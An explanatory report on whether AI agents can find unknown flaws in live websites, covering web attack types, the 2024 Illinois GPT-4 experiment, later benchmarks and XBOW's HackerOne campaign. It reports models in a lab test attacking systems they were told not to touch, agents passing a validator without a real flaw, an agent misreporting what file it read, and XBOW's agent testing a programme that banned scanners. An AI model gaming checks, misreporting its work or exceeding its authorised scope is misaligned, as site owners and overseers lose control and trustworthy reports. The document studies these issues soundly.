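# AI Agents and Unknown Flaws in Live Websites: Evidence, Ethics and Disclosure

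## How websites are tested for flaws, and what makes a live site different

Website security testing is the search for flaws, also called vulnerabilities, that let someone do what a site's owner did not intend to allow. People have done this work for decades with the help of automatic scanners, and since 2024 AI agents have done some of it too. An AI agent is a language model that acts in steps through tools such as a browser or a terminal, and reads each result before it chooses the next action. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of the published evidence by researchers at the US standards agency NIST and two universities, concludes that by November 2026 agents could find flaws in real software and prove them without human help, and that their findings were valid about as often as an expert's.

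A live website is one in real use, rather than a copy set up for testing, so anyone who tests it is handling other people's accounts, records and orders. How websites work partly determines whether an agent can find a previously unknown flaw in a live site and whether anyone should let it try.

### Browser, server, database

When someone clicks a link or submits a form, the browser sends a request to a server, a computer that answers such requests. On the simplest sites, the server returns the same stored page to everybody. Most large sites use code on the server to build pages on request, according to MDN's *Introduction to the server side*, a beginner's guide for web developers. The code reads the request, fetches data from a database, inserts the data into a page template and sends the finished page back. The same code controls who may see what. For example, a bank's server should show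 each customer only their own accounts.

A request to a website's server is only text, and the site's owner does not control who writes it. A form may offer three choices, but anyone with simple tools can send a fourth. According to MDN's *Website security*, most of the common attacks succeed because the server's code trusts data from the browser.

### Cross-site scripting, SQL injection and broken access control

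Suppose a recipe site lets readers leave comments, and the server puts each comment into the page exactly as typed. In an attack called cross-site scripting, someone posts a comment containing a script, a small program that every later visitor's browser will run. The browser runs it because it cannot by itself distinguish the site's scripts from a stranger's, according to IEEE's *Cross-site Scripting*. The script could copy the token that keeps a visitor logged in and send it to the attacker, who could then use the site as that visitor. In a milder variant, the site does not store the script but includes it in a response, as when a search page repeats the search term. The attacker then has to persuade a victim to click a link containing the script.

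SQL injection targets a site's database. Most sites use the language SQL to send commands to their databases, and server code often builds a command by combining fixed text with text that the visitor supplies. A library's catalogue might build the command "list the books whose author is ..." and fill the gap with whatever the visitor typed. This works as intended when the visitor types only an author's name. But if the visitor adds an instruction to list all members' home addresses, carelessly written code passes on the full text and the database carries out both instructions. According to course notes from Rutgers, the general problem is that the attacker's input changes which command runs. The usual remedy is to send the visitor's text to the database separately, marked as data, so that the database never treats it as an instruction.

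An attacker can exploit broken access control without entering any unusual text. StackHawk's *Broken Access Control*, a page by a security vendor, gives a typical case. A customer logs in and opens her invoice, number 1024. She changes the number in the address to 1025 and sees a stranger's invoice, because the server didn't check who owned it. Each request looks normal, so to spot the flaw, a tester has to understand what an invoice is and who should be able to read it.

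These flaws are common. MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues software errors, ranks cross-site scripting first, SQL injection second and missing authorization, a form of broken access control, fourth in its *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025). Broken access control leads the other standard ranking, *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025), by the software security non-profit OWASP. That ranking draws on data for over 2.8 million applications, and on average 3.73% of them had broken access control. The true share may well be higher, since OWASP says its data mostly cover what the industry can test for automatically. OWASP also describes cross-site scripting as frequent and low in impact, and SQL injection as rare and high in impact, so the number of flaws an agent finds is a poor measure of how serious they are.

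### What an agent adds to a scanner

An ordinary web scanner follows links, finds forms, sends each one a set of prepared requests and compares the replies with a list of known warning signs. It is fast and thorough within those limits, but it works poorly on anything several steps deep, such as a page that appears only after a user logs in, fills a basket and enters an address.

*WebMaze* (Zeng, Luo and Li, 2026) examined six scanners built on language models and found the same loop in all of them. The scanner reads a page or a reply, chooses an action based on everything it has tried so far, and adds the result to its notes before the next round. In the invoice example, an agent with two test accounts might notice that invoice numbers run in sequence, guess that the server does not check ownership, and use one account to request an invoice that belongs to the other. If the server refuses,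 the agent can drop the guess or test whether the "download as PDF" button makes the same check.

Human testers work in much this way. Happe and Cito (2025), in *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing*, describe professionals who form a hypothesis about a network from a few familiar signs and choose their attacks to match. Penetration testers break into systems so that the owners can fix the flaws before criminals exploit them. Happe and Cito, one of whom has done this work for 13 years, argue that much of it is pattern-matching, which language models do well.

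The loop also has weaknesses. The same agent, run repeatedly against the same test network, finds different flaws each time. Happe and Cito recount how the researcher Sean Heelan gave OpenAI's o3 model a portion of the Linux operating system's code that contained an unknown flaw. He ran the same prompt 100 times, and the model identified the flaw in 8 of them. Agents also depend on what the site sends them, which can be misleading. Zeng and colleagues planted decoy links and fake pages in 12 web applications and ran three of the scanners on them. On average, 93.0% of the distinct pages that the scanners requested were decoys, and warning the scanners about the decoys helped very little.

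### Conditions that change what a result means

A sandbox is an isolated copy or test environment, so attacking it affects nobody's real system. Researchers also like sandboxes because they often planted the flaws themselves and can count the ones an agent missed. On a live site, nobody knows how many flaws there are, so nobody can say what fraction an agent found. But sandboxes can be unrealistic. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) argue in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* that hacking puzzles often lack operational realism, and that tests built from published flaws lack the scope, noise and interactivity of live systems. Lbath and colleagues accept results on purpose-built targets only as supporting evidence.

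Whether the agent has the source code matters just as much. An agent with the code can search the files, follow a visitor's input from where it enters to where the program uses it, and test its suspicions. *Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026) cites a benchmark in which agents reproduce real flaws from source code. Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, running the model GLM-5.3, succeeded on 84.5% of the tasks. Someone who tests a stranger's website can usually see only what the server returns, so a score like that does not show how well an agent would do there. Having the source code also removes much of the need to touch a live site. Many websites run on the same freely available software, which a tester can install and attack on their own computer. But the code that a company wrote for its own site usually runs nowhere else that an outsider can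 reach.

An unknown flaw, or zero-day, is one that the people who could fix it do not yet know about. Happe and Cito contrast it with a one-day flaw, which has a fix that the site's operator has not applied. A tester can sometimes find a one-day flaw by reading a version number and looking it up. An unknown flaw can belong to a well-known type, such as cross-site scripting. A new instance on a site's search page is a zero-day until the site's owner learns of it.

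Finding a flaw is different from exploiting it, which means using it to obtain access, data or control. Lin and colleagues treated a finding as "verified only" if the tester had confirmed all the preconditions of a flaw but had not demonstrated its effect, for example by extracting data. Testers earned points for how hard an exploited flaw was to detect, plus points for how hard it was to exploit. For a verified-only flaw, they earned the detection points minus a fifth of the exploitation points. This is a sensible way to measure skill in a test the owner has agreed to, but the same incentive would encourage harm on a site whose owner has not agreed to testing.

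Access to a system is lawful only with authorisation, which is permission from the owner or the law. An owner who authorises testing usually sets a scope, which lists the systems testers may test and the methods they may use. Some owners run a bug bounty programme, a standing offer to pay for reports of flaws within the scope. Others publish a vulnerability disclosure policy, which explains how to report a flaw but usually offers no money and sometimes gives no permission to test.

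An agent may go beyond what its tester has permission to do. Happe and Cito describe an experiment in which researchers told several language models to attack only a laboratory network, and some of the models attacked systems that the instructions expressly forbade. Published success rates do not capture such violations because, as Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security*, a survey of 100 papers, success at the final task does not show whether an agent stayed within scope.

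### Why proof can do harm

To prove the invoice flaw on a live site, a tester has to fetch an invoice from another account. If that account belongs to a stranger, the tester has read the stranger's private data. A careful tester avoids this by opening two accounts and trying to read one's invoice from the other. Some sites, such as a hospital's, don't let outsiders open accounts, so proving the flaw there can itself breach someone's privacy.

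Testing for other flaws can leave traces on a site or disrupt it. A test script saved in a comment field runs in the browser of everyone who opens the page until someone removes it. To prove that a site accepts dangerous uploads, a tester may have to leave a file on the server. A clumsy test for SQL injection can alter records or delete whole tables, as Lin and colleagues warn, and large scans of a network can slow its services much as a deliberate flood of traffic would. *Cochise* (2026), a paper on a penetration-testing agent, adds that an exploit can crash its target and that repeated password guesses can lock people out of their accounts.

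All of this already applied to human testers, but agents add speed and unpredictability. They also create a new problem, because most run on a model in a company's cloud. Whatever the agent reads on the site, including personal data, goes to that company's servers. Happe and Cito observe that knowledge of the flaw goes there too.

When Lin's team ran agents on a university's network, a researcher watched the agents throughout and could stop them, while the university's IT staff monitored the network. When an agent tests a site uninvited, nobody at the site is working with the testers. The site's staff may see the requests in their logs, but they cannot easily tell a well-meant test from the start of an attack.

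### What would count as good evidence

Careful testing tends to produce weaker proof, because the tester stops early. Four things should persuade an outsider that an agent found an unknown flaw in a live site: the owner confirmed the flaw, nobody had reported it before, and the claimant says both how many sites the agent tried and how much of the work people did.

Confirmation matters because agents produce false positives (reports of flaws that don't exist) and can write them up convincingly. Lbath and colleagues count a discovery as correct only when the software's maintainer, the vendor or an independent check has confirmed it. The confirmation rates they give range from about 5% of the reports that curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received in 2025 to 97% at wolfSSL, an encryption library. Curl's maintainer found most of the reports invalid in 2025 but described a high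 volume of good ones a year later. For a website's own code, the owner is usually the best judge, and often the only one, because nobody else can see the code or the database behind the page.

The owner, or the bounty platform that handles the reports, is also the one who knows whether a report is a duplicate. A duplicate is still evidence of an agent's ability if the agent had not read about the flaw, but it does not show that the flaw was unknown. Duplicates used to be fairly rare for the best-hidden flaws. Lbath and colleagues cite an estimate that other people rediscover only about 5.7% of privately held zero-days in a year. If many people now point similar models at the same sites, there will probably be more overlap. Coordinated disclosure, the custom of telling the owner privately and publishing only after a fix or a deadline, rests on the assumption that overlap is rare.

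The number of confirmed flaws is hard to interpret without the number of sites tested, since ten flaws across twenty sites is a far higher rate than ten across twenty thousand. Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites*, ran an agent on about 50 live sites and reported one flaw, but could not reach the site's owner to confirm it. Company announcements can list plenty of confirmed flaws without stating how many sites the agent tested and found nothing on. A claim such as "Nine in ten of our reports were valid" covers only the reports the agent filed, and it may still have found nothing on most of the sites it visited. The number of attempts per site should also be reported, because an agent may find a flaw in only a small share of its attempts, as in Heelan's result of 8 in 100.

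Lbath and colleagues use a scale from A0 to A5, modelled on the levels of self-driving cars, that defines each level by the work left to a person. At A2 the system carries out specific steps that a human dictates. At A3 it plans and runs the task, but someone still prepares each target or helps the agent when it gets stuck. At A4 it completes the task on a given target alone, and at A5 it also picks its own targets. Having a person check the results afterwards does not lower the level, because someone has to check them to know how many are right. With websites, however, if the agent's operators discard its bad reports before the owner sees them, the owner's confirmation rate measures the agent and its operators together. Judging the agent by itself would also require the number of discarded reports.

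## The University of Illinois experiment of 2024: fifty websites and one flaw

Fang and colleagues reported one flaw from about 50 live websites, in a few paragraphs of a paper that is mostly about sandbox tests. The five researchers, at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, published the paper in February 2024, when the strongest model they could use was OpenAI's GPT-4. They wanted to know whether a language model could break into a website without help and without knowing its flaws beforehand. Adams (2024), in *How CS professor and team discovered that LLM agents can hack websites*, quotes the group's professor, Daniel Kang, as saying that it was the first such demonstration he knew of.

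### Fifteen flaws in a sandbox

The agent was simple enough to build in as few as 85 lines of code. Fang's team connected GPT-4 to a browser that a program can control, a terminal for typing commands, and a tool for running code. They gave it six public documents about web attacks and told it in the prompt to be creative, follow promising strategies through, and try something else when one failed. An OpenAI service kept track of the agent's earlier steps.

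The team built working websites as targets, each with a database and server code. The sites contained 15 flaws in total, of which the team rated four easy, six medium and five hard. For each flaw, the agent had a goal, such as stealing a user's private information, and ten minutes to reach it. The researchers did not tell it which kind of flaw to look for. It got five tries at each, and one success was enough, because an attacker only needs to get in once.

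GPT-4 exploited 11 of the 15 flaws (73.3%) within five tries, and 32 of its 75 individual tries (42.7%) succeeded. The rates differ because some flaws worked for it only some of the time. It succeeded at the simple SQL injection in every try, but at three other flaws in only one try out of five. One success was an SQL injection on a site that returned no error messages, so the agent had to work out the database's structure from indirect signs. Another kind of SQL injection took it 44 actions on average, including dead ends.

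One of the four flaws the agent never exploited was an authorization bypass, a form of broken access control in which the attacker has to pass as an administrator.

The other models did far worse. GPT-3.5 completed one SQL injection, and eight open models, whose weights anyone can download, failed at every attack. The best of the eight, OpenChat 3.5, attempted the right kind of attack in about a quarter of its runs but could not use the site's replies to complete it. GPT-4 could, but its success rate within five tries fell to 13% when the team removed both the six documents and the detailed prompt.

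### The live test

Fang's team then tested their best agent on about 50 real websites. They excluded sites that serve the same stored pages to everyone and sites built from well-secured templates, since neither kind offers much to attack. Among the rest, they looked for older sites, assuming nobody was maintaining them.

The agent found a cross-site scripting flaw on one of the fifty websites. The site recorded no personal information, so the researchers concluded that the flaw did no concrete harm. They looked for contact details for the site's creator but found none, so they chose to withhold the site's name until they could report the flaw. If nobody maintains the site, the flaw may never be fixed.

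One in 50 is 2%, but a single success is too little evidence for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.05% to 11%, and any true rate in that range is compatible with the result. At a true rate of 0.05%, a sample of 50 websites would produce at least one success only about one time in 40, and at 11% it would produce one or none about as rarely.

Even this range assumes a random sample, but the researchers picked sites they thought likely to be vulnerable, so the result gives no rate for the web as a whole. It gives no good rate for old, neglected sites either, because the researchers do not describe where they looked or how they chose among the candidates. The agent found a flaw on 2% of the sites, but the share that had one could be much higher.

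Fang's team did not compare the agent with a professional tester or an ordinary scanner on the live sites. If a tester had spent an hour on each site, readers would know whether the other 49 were mostly sound or the agent had missed a lot. The agent's success would also be much less interesting if an ordinary scanner had found the same cross-site scripting flaw. The team doesn't report how many times the agent ran on each site or how they checked the flaw.

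The missing number of runs also affects the cost. In the paper's analysis, a run cost $4.19 on average. The researchers divided this by the sandbox success rate of 42.7% to get $9.81 per website, compared with about $80 for a human analyst. But that calculation only makes sense if every site has a flaw and the odds of success are similar to those in the sandbox. One run on each of the fifty live sites would cost about $210 for the one flaw found, and five runs on each would cost about $1,050.

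The cost estimate for a person is just as rough. It rests on the researchers' guess that a person needs 20 minutes to check a site for a flaw, at $50 an hour, with five attempts. At that speed and rate, having a person check each of the 50 live sites once would cost about $830. The agent may well have been cheaper per site, but we can't compare the cost per flaw without knowing what a person would have found.

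### Permission and secrecy

In their ethics statement, Fang and colleagues write that they tested the agents on sandboxed websites to avoid affecting real systems or breaking the law. This is true of the tests on the 15 flaws but cannot be true of the test on the 50 live sites, which were real systems. The latest version of the paper still contains both the statement and the live test. The researchers do not mention asking any owner for permission, and they almost certainly did not have it for the site with the flaw, since they could not find anyone to contact. The live test may have done no damage, but whether it is right to test strangers' sites without asking does not depend only on damage.

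The university's own account also contains the contradiction. In it, Adams writes that the team ran its tests only on secure sandboxed websites, then quotes the paper's claim that the agent can find flaws in real ones.

The team was more cautious about publishing its methods. It withheld the full prompt, the names of the six documents and the detailed steps for reproducing the work, but offered the prompt and other details to researchers on request. It told OpenAI about the findings before publication. At the time, OpenAI's service did not block this use of GPT-4. Kang later suggested offering the public a limited model and reserving a less restricted one for authorised developers.

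Secrecy kept outsiders from checking the results. In *No, LLM Agents Cannot Autonomously "Hack" Websites*, a reply written the same month, the security researcher Rohlf (2024) found it strange to withhold so much about attacks that were not new. He doubted that describing the prompts and the test sites would have put anyone at risk. He has a point about the test sites, which the team had built itself. The prompt is a harder case, because the team's experiment showed that the prompt and documents together made the difference between a poor agent and a good one.

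### What the critics got right

Rohlf mainly objected that the paper had no baseline. Tools such as sqlmap, a free program that finds and exploits SQL injection flaws, had automated many of these attacks for years by trying large numbers of prepared inputs. Without a comparison, he argued, nobody could tell whether GPT-4 gave an attacker anything new. He also noticed that in one successful attack the agent had read source code to learn how the site built its database command. Visitors to a live site don't normally see that code, so at least this attack may have been easier than it would be on the open web.

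Rohlf claimed too much when he wrote that the one cross-site scripting flaw in the live test "was not exploitable". The researchers had written only that the site held no personal information. A script on such a site could still show visitors a false page or send them to another site.

Within two months the same group published a test that partly answered him. Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, collected 15 published flaws in real, freely available software, mostly web applications, and reproduced them in a sandbox. An agent using GPT-4 exploited 87% of them within five tries when it could read the public description of each flaw. Nine other models and two widely used security tools, ZAP and Metasploit, exploited none, although the team could not run the tools on every flaw.

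Rohlf objected again, in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024). According to The Stack, a technology news site, he pointed out that the agent could search the web and that he had found public exploits for 11 of the flaws, often in the first search result. So the 87% may largely measure how well GPT-4 finds and applies other people's work. This is quite different from discovering a flaw, but it is still a useful skill for an attacker, and the nine other models lacked it despite having the same tools.

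When the researchers removed the descriptions, GPT-4's score fell from 87% to 7%, or one flaw in 15. It identified the right flaw in a third of the cases but could exploit only one of them. In February, also without descriptions, it had exploited 73.3% of the flaws on sites that the team had built. The two agents were much alike, so most of the gap probably comes from the targets. Real software is larger and harder to navigate than a small site built around a flaw. Given this gap, one flaw in 50 live sites seems about as good a result as anyone should have expected from GPT-4. The researchers now called the February targets "toy websites" and treated it as an open question whether agents could hack real-world systems.

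### Teams of agents and a harder test

A lone agent tended to choose one type of attack and stick with it. *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2026) describes the group's next system, which splits the work among several agents. A planning agent explores the site and decides what to attack. A manager then picks from six specialists, such as one for SQL injection and one for cross-site scripting, and passes what each learns to the next. The paper first circulated in 2024, and the system still used GPT-4.

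On 14 published web flaws, again in a sandbox, the team of agents succeeded on 42% within five tries, and 18% of single tries succeeded. The five-try score was twice that of a lone agent that was not given descriptions of the flaws. The team cost $24.40 per success. This time the researchers made sure the agents did not look the flaws up online. The team still failed when a flaw could be reached only through an address that no page on the site linked to.

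"Zero-day" has a narrower meaning here than usual. The flaws were public and the software's maintainers knew about them, but the agents did not. This is a fair way to test whether an agent can find a flaw from scratch. However, every target has at least one flaw already known to be exploitable, whereas a live site may have no exploitable flaw.

The same is true of *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025), the group's larger test. It has 40 critical flaws in freely available web applications, each running in its own sandbox. A program checks whether the agent has achieved any of eight goals, such as reading secret files, changing the database or logging in as the administrator. *CVE-Bench* reports that agents running GPT-4o exploited up to 13% of the flaws without a description and 25% with one, but elsewhere it gives 13% as the score with a description. *CyberEvolver* (2026), a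 later paper on hacking agents, lists lower figures for the original test, at most 10% without a description and 12.5% with one. By all these figures, the agents failed on at least three quarters of the flaws.

CVE-Bench also bears on Rohlf's complaint about older tools. The team of agents did much better than a simpler agent built for hacking puzzles, partly because the researchers had equipped its SQL specialist with sqlmap. When the team had no description of the flaw, 68% of its successes were attacks that got into the database, which sqlmap helps with. In one case sqlmap had already located the flaw, but the agents tried 12 attacks of their own, all of which failed, before they went back to it. Rohlf was right that existing tools could do much of this work. The agents added judgement about where to point the tool and what to do with its output, but in 2025 that judgement was still patchy.

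The group publicly released the data and code for CVE-Bench, but at OpenAI's request it had withheld the code and prompts for the team of agents.

### Where the scores stand in 2026

GPT-4's record is a poor guide to current models. According to *CyberEvolver*, OpenAI reported in February 2026 that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% on CVE-Bench without being given the source code or a description of the flaws. OpenAI used 34 of the 40 tasks and the first version of the test, and a later audit found problems with that version's grading. The score is therefore only roughly comparable with those from 2025, but grading problems probably do not explain most of such a large rise.

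A score of 90% also leaves the test little room to measure further progress. *ExploitBench* (2026), which introduces a test built on much larger programs, describes the flaws in CVE-Bench and similar web tests as qualitatively simpler. It treats an attack on a web application as essentially one step that either succeeds or fails. This description gives too little weight to the search that comes before that step, which is where the Illinois agents usually failed.

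Newer tests more closely resemble a search for unknown flaws. The web part of *AgentCyberRange* (2026) has 110 flaws, 18 of which were undisclosed, so no agent could have read about them. The applications still run in isolated containers.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Some of the challenges require finding a new flaw, while others can be solved by exploiting a known one in a realistic configuration. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, but none in the highest category, "Elite". The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14%, 15% and 17%, and also none of the Elite challenges.

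## XBOW's bug bounty campaign of 2025: a thousand reports on company websites

The Illinois researchers found nobody who could confirm the one flaw their agent reported. XBOW, a start-up that sells an AI agent for penetration testing, ran its agent on HackerOne, a platform where companies invite reports, publish what outsiders may test and judge the reports they receive. By 24 June 2025, XBOW had submitted nearly 1,060 reports and ranked first in the United States, according to *The Road to Top 1* by its head of security, Nico Waisman.

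The announcement was also an advertisement. It ended with an offer of a demo, and XBOW had just raised $75 million, according to TechRepublic's *AI Bug Hunter Sets Milestone By Claiming Top Spot on HackerOne's Leaderboard* (2025). But the companies that received the reports decided what each one was worth, so the figures are more credible than a vendor's usual account of its own product.

### How XBOW chose its targets

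XBOW started with hacking puzzles, then wrote 104 practice scenarios of its own. Next it ran its agent on freely available web applications and found unknown flaws in them. The agent had the source code, and such applications tend to be smaller and simpler than a large company's live systems, as Waisman (2025) later acknowledged in *XBOW on HackerOne*. The first live results were modest. HackerOne's co-founder Prins writes in *Welcome, Hackbots* that XBOW submitted 65 reports between September 2024 and February 2025, counted 20 of them as critical and reached 11th place in the US.

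To test more sites, XBOW had to automate reading the rules. HackerOne lists hundreds of thousands of possible targets, and owners write their policies for people to read. XBOW used language models, with some correction by hand, to turn the policies into a database of web addresses. It then scored each site on features such as login forms, the number of pages the agent could reach and whether there was a firewall, and sent the agent to the sites that seemed most likely to yield valuable finds. Large companies often keep several near-copies of a site, which probably share the same flaws, so XBOW compared the pages' text and screenshots to avoid repeating tests.

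The agent started work only after that. XBOW's founder, Oege de Moor, described this stage in CyberScoop's *Is XBOW's success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?*. Someone gives the agent a web address and perhaps some login details, and it works alone until it reports what it has exploited. Each task has a time limit. If a task takes more than 100 attempts, XBOW's engineers see it as a sign that the system needs adjusting.

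XBOW worked without people only in the middle of the process, although Waisman wrote that it "requires no human input". People corrected the scopes, built the scoring system and tuned the agent. XBOW's security team also reviewed every report before submission, because HackerOne's rules of February 2025 required a person to confirm each finding. The rules also held operators responsible for their agents.

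This is roughly level A4 on the scale Lbath and colleagues use, where an agent completes the task alone on a target someone else supplied. Waisman didn't say how many findings the reviewers rejected, so the agent's own accuracy is unknown.

### Why the model's own verdict was not enough

In *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, XBOW researcher Dolan-Gavitt (2025) used a medical example to help explain why language models produce so many false positives. A test is right 99% of the time, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Among a million people, 100 are ill, and the test flags 99 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 healthy people, or 9,999. Someone who tests positive therefore has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

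Flaws are also rare among a website's forms and addresses, so a model that judged each form or address with 99% accuracy could still report more false positives than real flaws.

Letting the agent run commands does not solve this. Dolan-Gavitt showed a case in which an agent reported reading a server's password file, but had actually read the one on its own machine because of a mistake in its command.

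XBOW asked the agent for evidence and had a separate program, which it called a validator, check it. For cross-site scripting, the agent submits a web address, and the validator opens it in a real browser to check whether the script runs on the target's site. For SQL injection, the validator can require two requests, one that should make the database wait one second and one that should make it wait five. It sends both and times the replies. If the delays match the expected waits, the database is carrying out a visitor's instructions.

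This arrangement lets the agent improvise without changing the standard of proof. For example, the agent can rework its request when a site expects the input in an unusual format. However, some of XBOW's validators used a language model, so the confirmation was not always independent of one.

In the best check, the site's owner hides a long random string where no visitor should be able to read it, and an agent that returns the string has almost certainly found a way in. XBOW could do this with software on its own machines, but on someone else's live site it had to rely on flaws that can be detected from outside. These include cross-site scripting and cache poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the stored copy of a page that a site serves to its visitors. XBOW's check for cache poisoning could have broken pages for real visitors, so the validator added a random element to each request to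 keep the damaged copy away from them. Dolan-Gavitt expected somewhat more false positives from the outside checks for SQL injection and for reading files on the server.

Broken access control is much harder to confirm this way. A program can detect that one account has opened another account's invoice, but it can't determine whether the site's owner meant to allow that. Some home storage systems, for example, are designed to let their users read every file on the machine, and a validator would report this as a flaw.

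Making a validation check stricter rejects more false findings but discards more real flaws. Models also exploited gaps in the checks. Dolan-Gavitt described three occasions on which an agent passed the cross-site scripting validator without finding a flaw, and XBOW then had to repair the validator. He put "zero false positives" in the title of his talk, but de Moor told CyberScoop the false positive rate was between 0 and 10%, depending on the type of flaw. XBOW still counted validation among the hardest problems in AI security in its 2026 *War Stories with Brendan Dolan-Gavitt*.

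### What the owners decided

Waisman's post gives the status of 1,044 reports, slightly fewer than the total of nearly 1,060.

| Status | Reports | Share of listed reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Resolved: the owner accepted the flaw and closed the case | 130 | 12.5% |
| Triaged: the owner acknowledged the flaw but had not resolved it | 303 | 29.0% |
| New | 33 | 3.2% |
| Pending review | 125 | 12.0% |
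| Duplicate | 208 | 19.9% |
| Informative: the owner saw nothing to act on | 209 | 20.0% |
| Not applicable | 36 | 3.4% |

Owners had accepted 433 reports, which was 41.5% of all those listed and 48.9% of the 886 they had decided on. The remaining 158 were new or pending.

In the same post, Waisman wrote that "every submission was confirmed by the program owners" as a real and actionable problem, but his own figures show that owners had not yet ruled on 158 of the reports and had declined to act on hundreds more. De Moor's claim that XBOW had validated every bug it reported is easier to defend, because it refers to the company's own checks.

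Probably fewer than half the reports were false. Most duplicates describe a real flaw that somebody else reported first, though a few may repeat an earlier report that was itself invalid. According to XBOW, many of the informative reports concerned flaws that a programme's rules excluded, such as cache poisoning or errors in another company's software. If every duplicate and every informative report described a real flaw, 850 of the 886 decided reports, or 96%, were technically correct. The true figure lies between 49% and 96%, and de Moor's estimate of false positives would put it near the top. Only the 433 count as evidence that an agent can find unknown flaws in live websites, and they are enough to show that it can.

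The acceptance rate also depends heavily on which company is judging. In an online discussion of the campaign, copied on the site frontpage, a reader tallied XBOW's closed reports by programme. Walt Disney had accepted 22 of 24 and AT&T only 3 of 43. Another reader noted that AT&T's rules exclude far more. Disney's acceptance rate was about thirteen times AT&T's. The agent's ability wouldn't vary that much between companies, so much of the difference probably comes from the rules, or from how well XBOW followed them.

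HackerOne's own count supports XBOW's tally. Its *Hacker-Powered Security Report* (2025), which covers the year to June 2025, found that 49% of reports from AI agents were valid, about the same rate as XBOW's. According to Williams, in *How AI Security Is Transforming Offensive Security*, there were little more than 1,100 such reports in all, so XBOW must have supplied most of them and the two figures largely cover the same reports.

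The post leaves out how many sites the agent tested without finding anything, so the 433 accepted reports give no success rate per site.

### Severity and the meaning of first place

According to XBOW, owners rated 54 of its reports critical, 242 high, 524 medium and 65 low over the 90 days before the post. A third of these 885 ratings are high or critical. Owners had accepted only 433 reports since the campaign began, however, so at least 452 of the ratings belong to reports they had not accepted. Waisman did not say how many of the 54 critical reports had been accepted.

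Judging by HackerOne's figures, most of XBOW's accepted reports probably concerned cross-site scripting. Williams writes that this type of flaw made up 78% of the valid reports from AI agents, and Expert Insights' *HackerOne* gives the number of valid reports as just over 560, from six agents. About 120 of them therefore concerned something else. Even if XBOW had sent all 120, some 310 of its 433 accepted reports, or 72%, would have been cross-site scripting, provided the two counts cover the same reports.

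Dolan-Gavitt explained this in the same online discussion by saying that cross-site scripting is very common. It is also the flaw that a validator can confirm most clearly from outside. Casey Ellis, the founder of the rival platform Bugcrowd, told CyberScoop that the flaws such agents find vary widely in impact but are all fairly easy to test for and confirm with software. XBOW's validators limited false reports, and they probably also determined much of what the agent could find.

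The serious flaws XBOW lists include SQL injection and remote code execution, which lets an attacker run programs on the server. XBOW also found a previously unknown cross-site scripting flaw in GlobalProtect, a remote-access product from Palo Alto Networks, that affected more than 2,000 machines.

The ranking is weak evidence of such finds because it is based on points. According to HackerOne's *Reputation*, a tester gains 7 points when an owner accepts a report, and between 10 and 50 more if the owner pays a bounty, depending on how the sum compares with the programme's usual payments. A tester with a hundred minor reports accepted without a bounty would therefore get 700 points, more than the 570 for a tester with ten brilliant reports that all earn the top bonus.

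Weak reports do little harm to a tester's rank. A tester loses no points for a report marked informative, so XBOW's 209 did not hurt its rank, though someone at each company had to read them. A tester loses 5 points if the owner closes a report as not applicable, but none if the tester withdraws it first. XBOW's team had withdrawn most of its 36 not-applicable reports.

HackerOne also publishes a severity measure called Impact, which is the average number of points per bounty on a scale from 0 to 50. XBOW scored about 17. A bounty above the programme's average earns at least 25 points, unless it is an early one in a new programme, which automatically gets the lowest bonus. Most of XBOW's bounties must therefore have been either below average or early ones in new programmes. Prins told CyberScoop that tools like XBOW excelled in volume but not yet in business impact. De Moor disagreed and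 promised to publish more complex examples.

Although XBOW ranked first, De Moor said that its bounties so far came to less than the cost of running the agent. Human testers complained, reasonably, that a company with investors and a staff of engineers was competing against individuals. HackerOne soon split the ranking into one list for individuals and another for groups and companies. Prins explained the change in HackerOne's *Hacking in the Age of AI*.

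### Removed for using an automatic scanner

Waisman mentioned in passing that one programme had removed XBOW because the programme did not allow "automatic scanners". He presented this as one of a few minor problems in reading the policies.

The incident was small, but the agent clearly worked outside its permission. XBOW had presumably taken its targets from the owner's published scope, but the owner had also ruled out automatic tools. The owner evidently saw no important difference between the agent and a scanner, though XBOW might have argued that its agent reasons about each site. The decision was the owner's to make. HackerOne's *Code of Conduct* lets each programme add its own rules and penalise testers who break them.

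The mistake here seems to have come before the agent started, when XBOW turned the owner's policy into a list of targets. In Happe and Cito's laboratory example, by contrast, the models disobeyed their instructions. An agent can follow its instructions and still lack authorisation if the people or programs that wrote them misread the rules. A human tester who reads one policy at a time can make the same error, but not on hundreds of programmes at once.

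Such restrictions are common. pwnkit's *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026), by a developer of another AI testing tool, searched the policies of 590 programmes for words such as "automated" and "scanner". It classed 131 of them (22%) as banning automation and 198 (34%) as discouraging or limiting it. Another 259 (44%) had no rule on automation, and only two explicitly allowed it. A keyword search will misread some policies, so these numbers are approximate.

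The audit also found that 23 of the 292 paying programmes gave no usable machine-readable list of targets and set out their scope only in the policy text. An agent that relied on the list would skip these programmes if it was cautious, or else guess which targets it was allowed to test.

In mid-2025, Prins's *What We've Learned from 5 Months of Hackbot Activity* suggested that site owners rewrite their bans on automated testing and judge reports by quality, regardless of how the tester found the flaw. This makes sense for judging reports, but it helps less if an owner fears that the testing itself will harm a live site, because testing that produces a good report can still cause an outage.

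### AI testers on bounty platforms since the campaign

XBOW stopped competing in August 2025. Waisman wrote that it had ranked first worldwide for the second quarter, and that this settled whether an autonomous hacker could match a human one. The ranking can't settle that because its points system rewards volume, but it does show that an agent and its operators could find minor flaws faster than anyone else on the platform.

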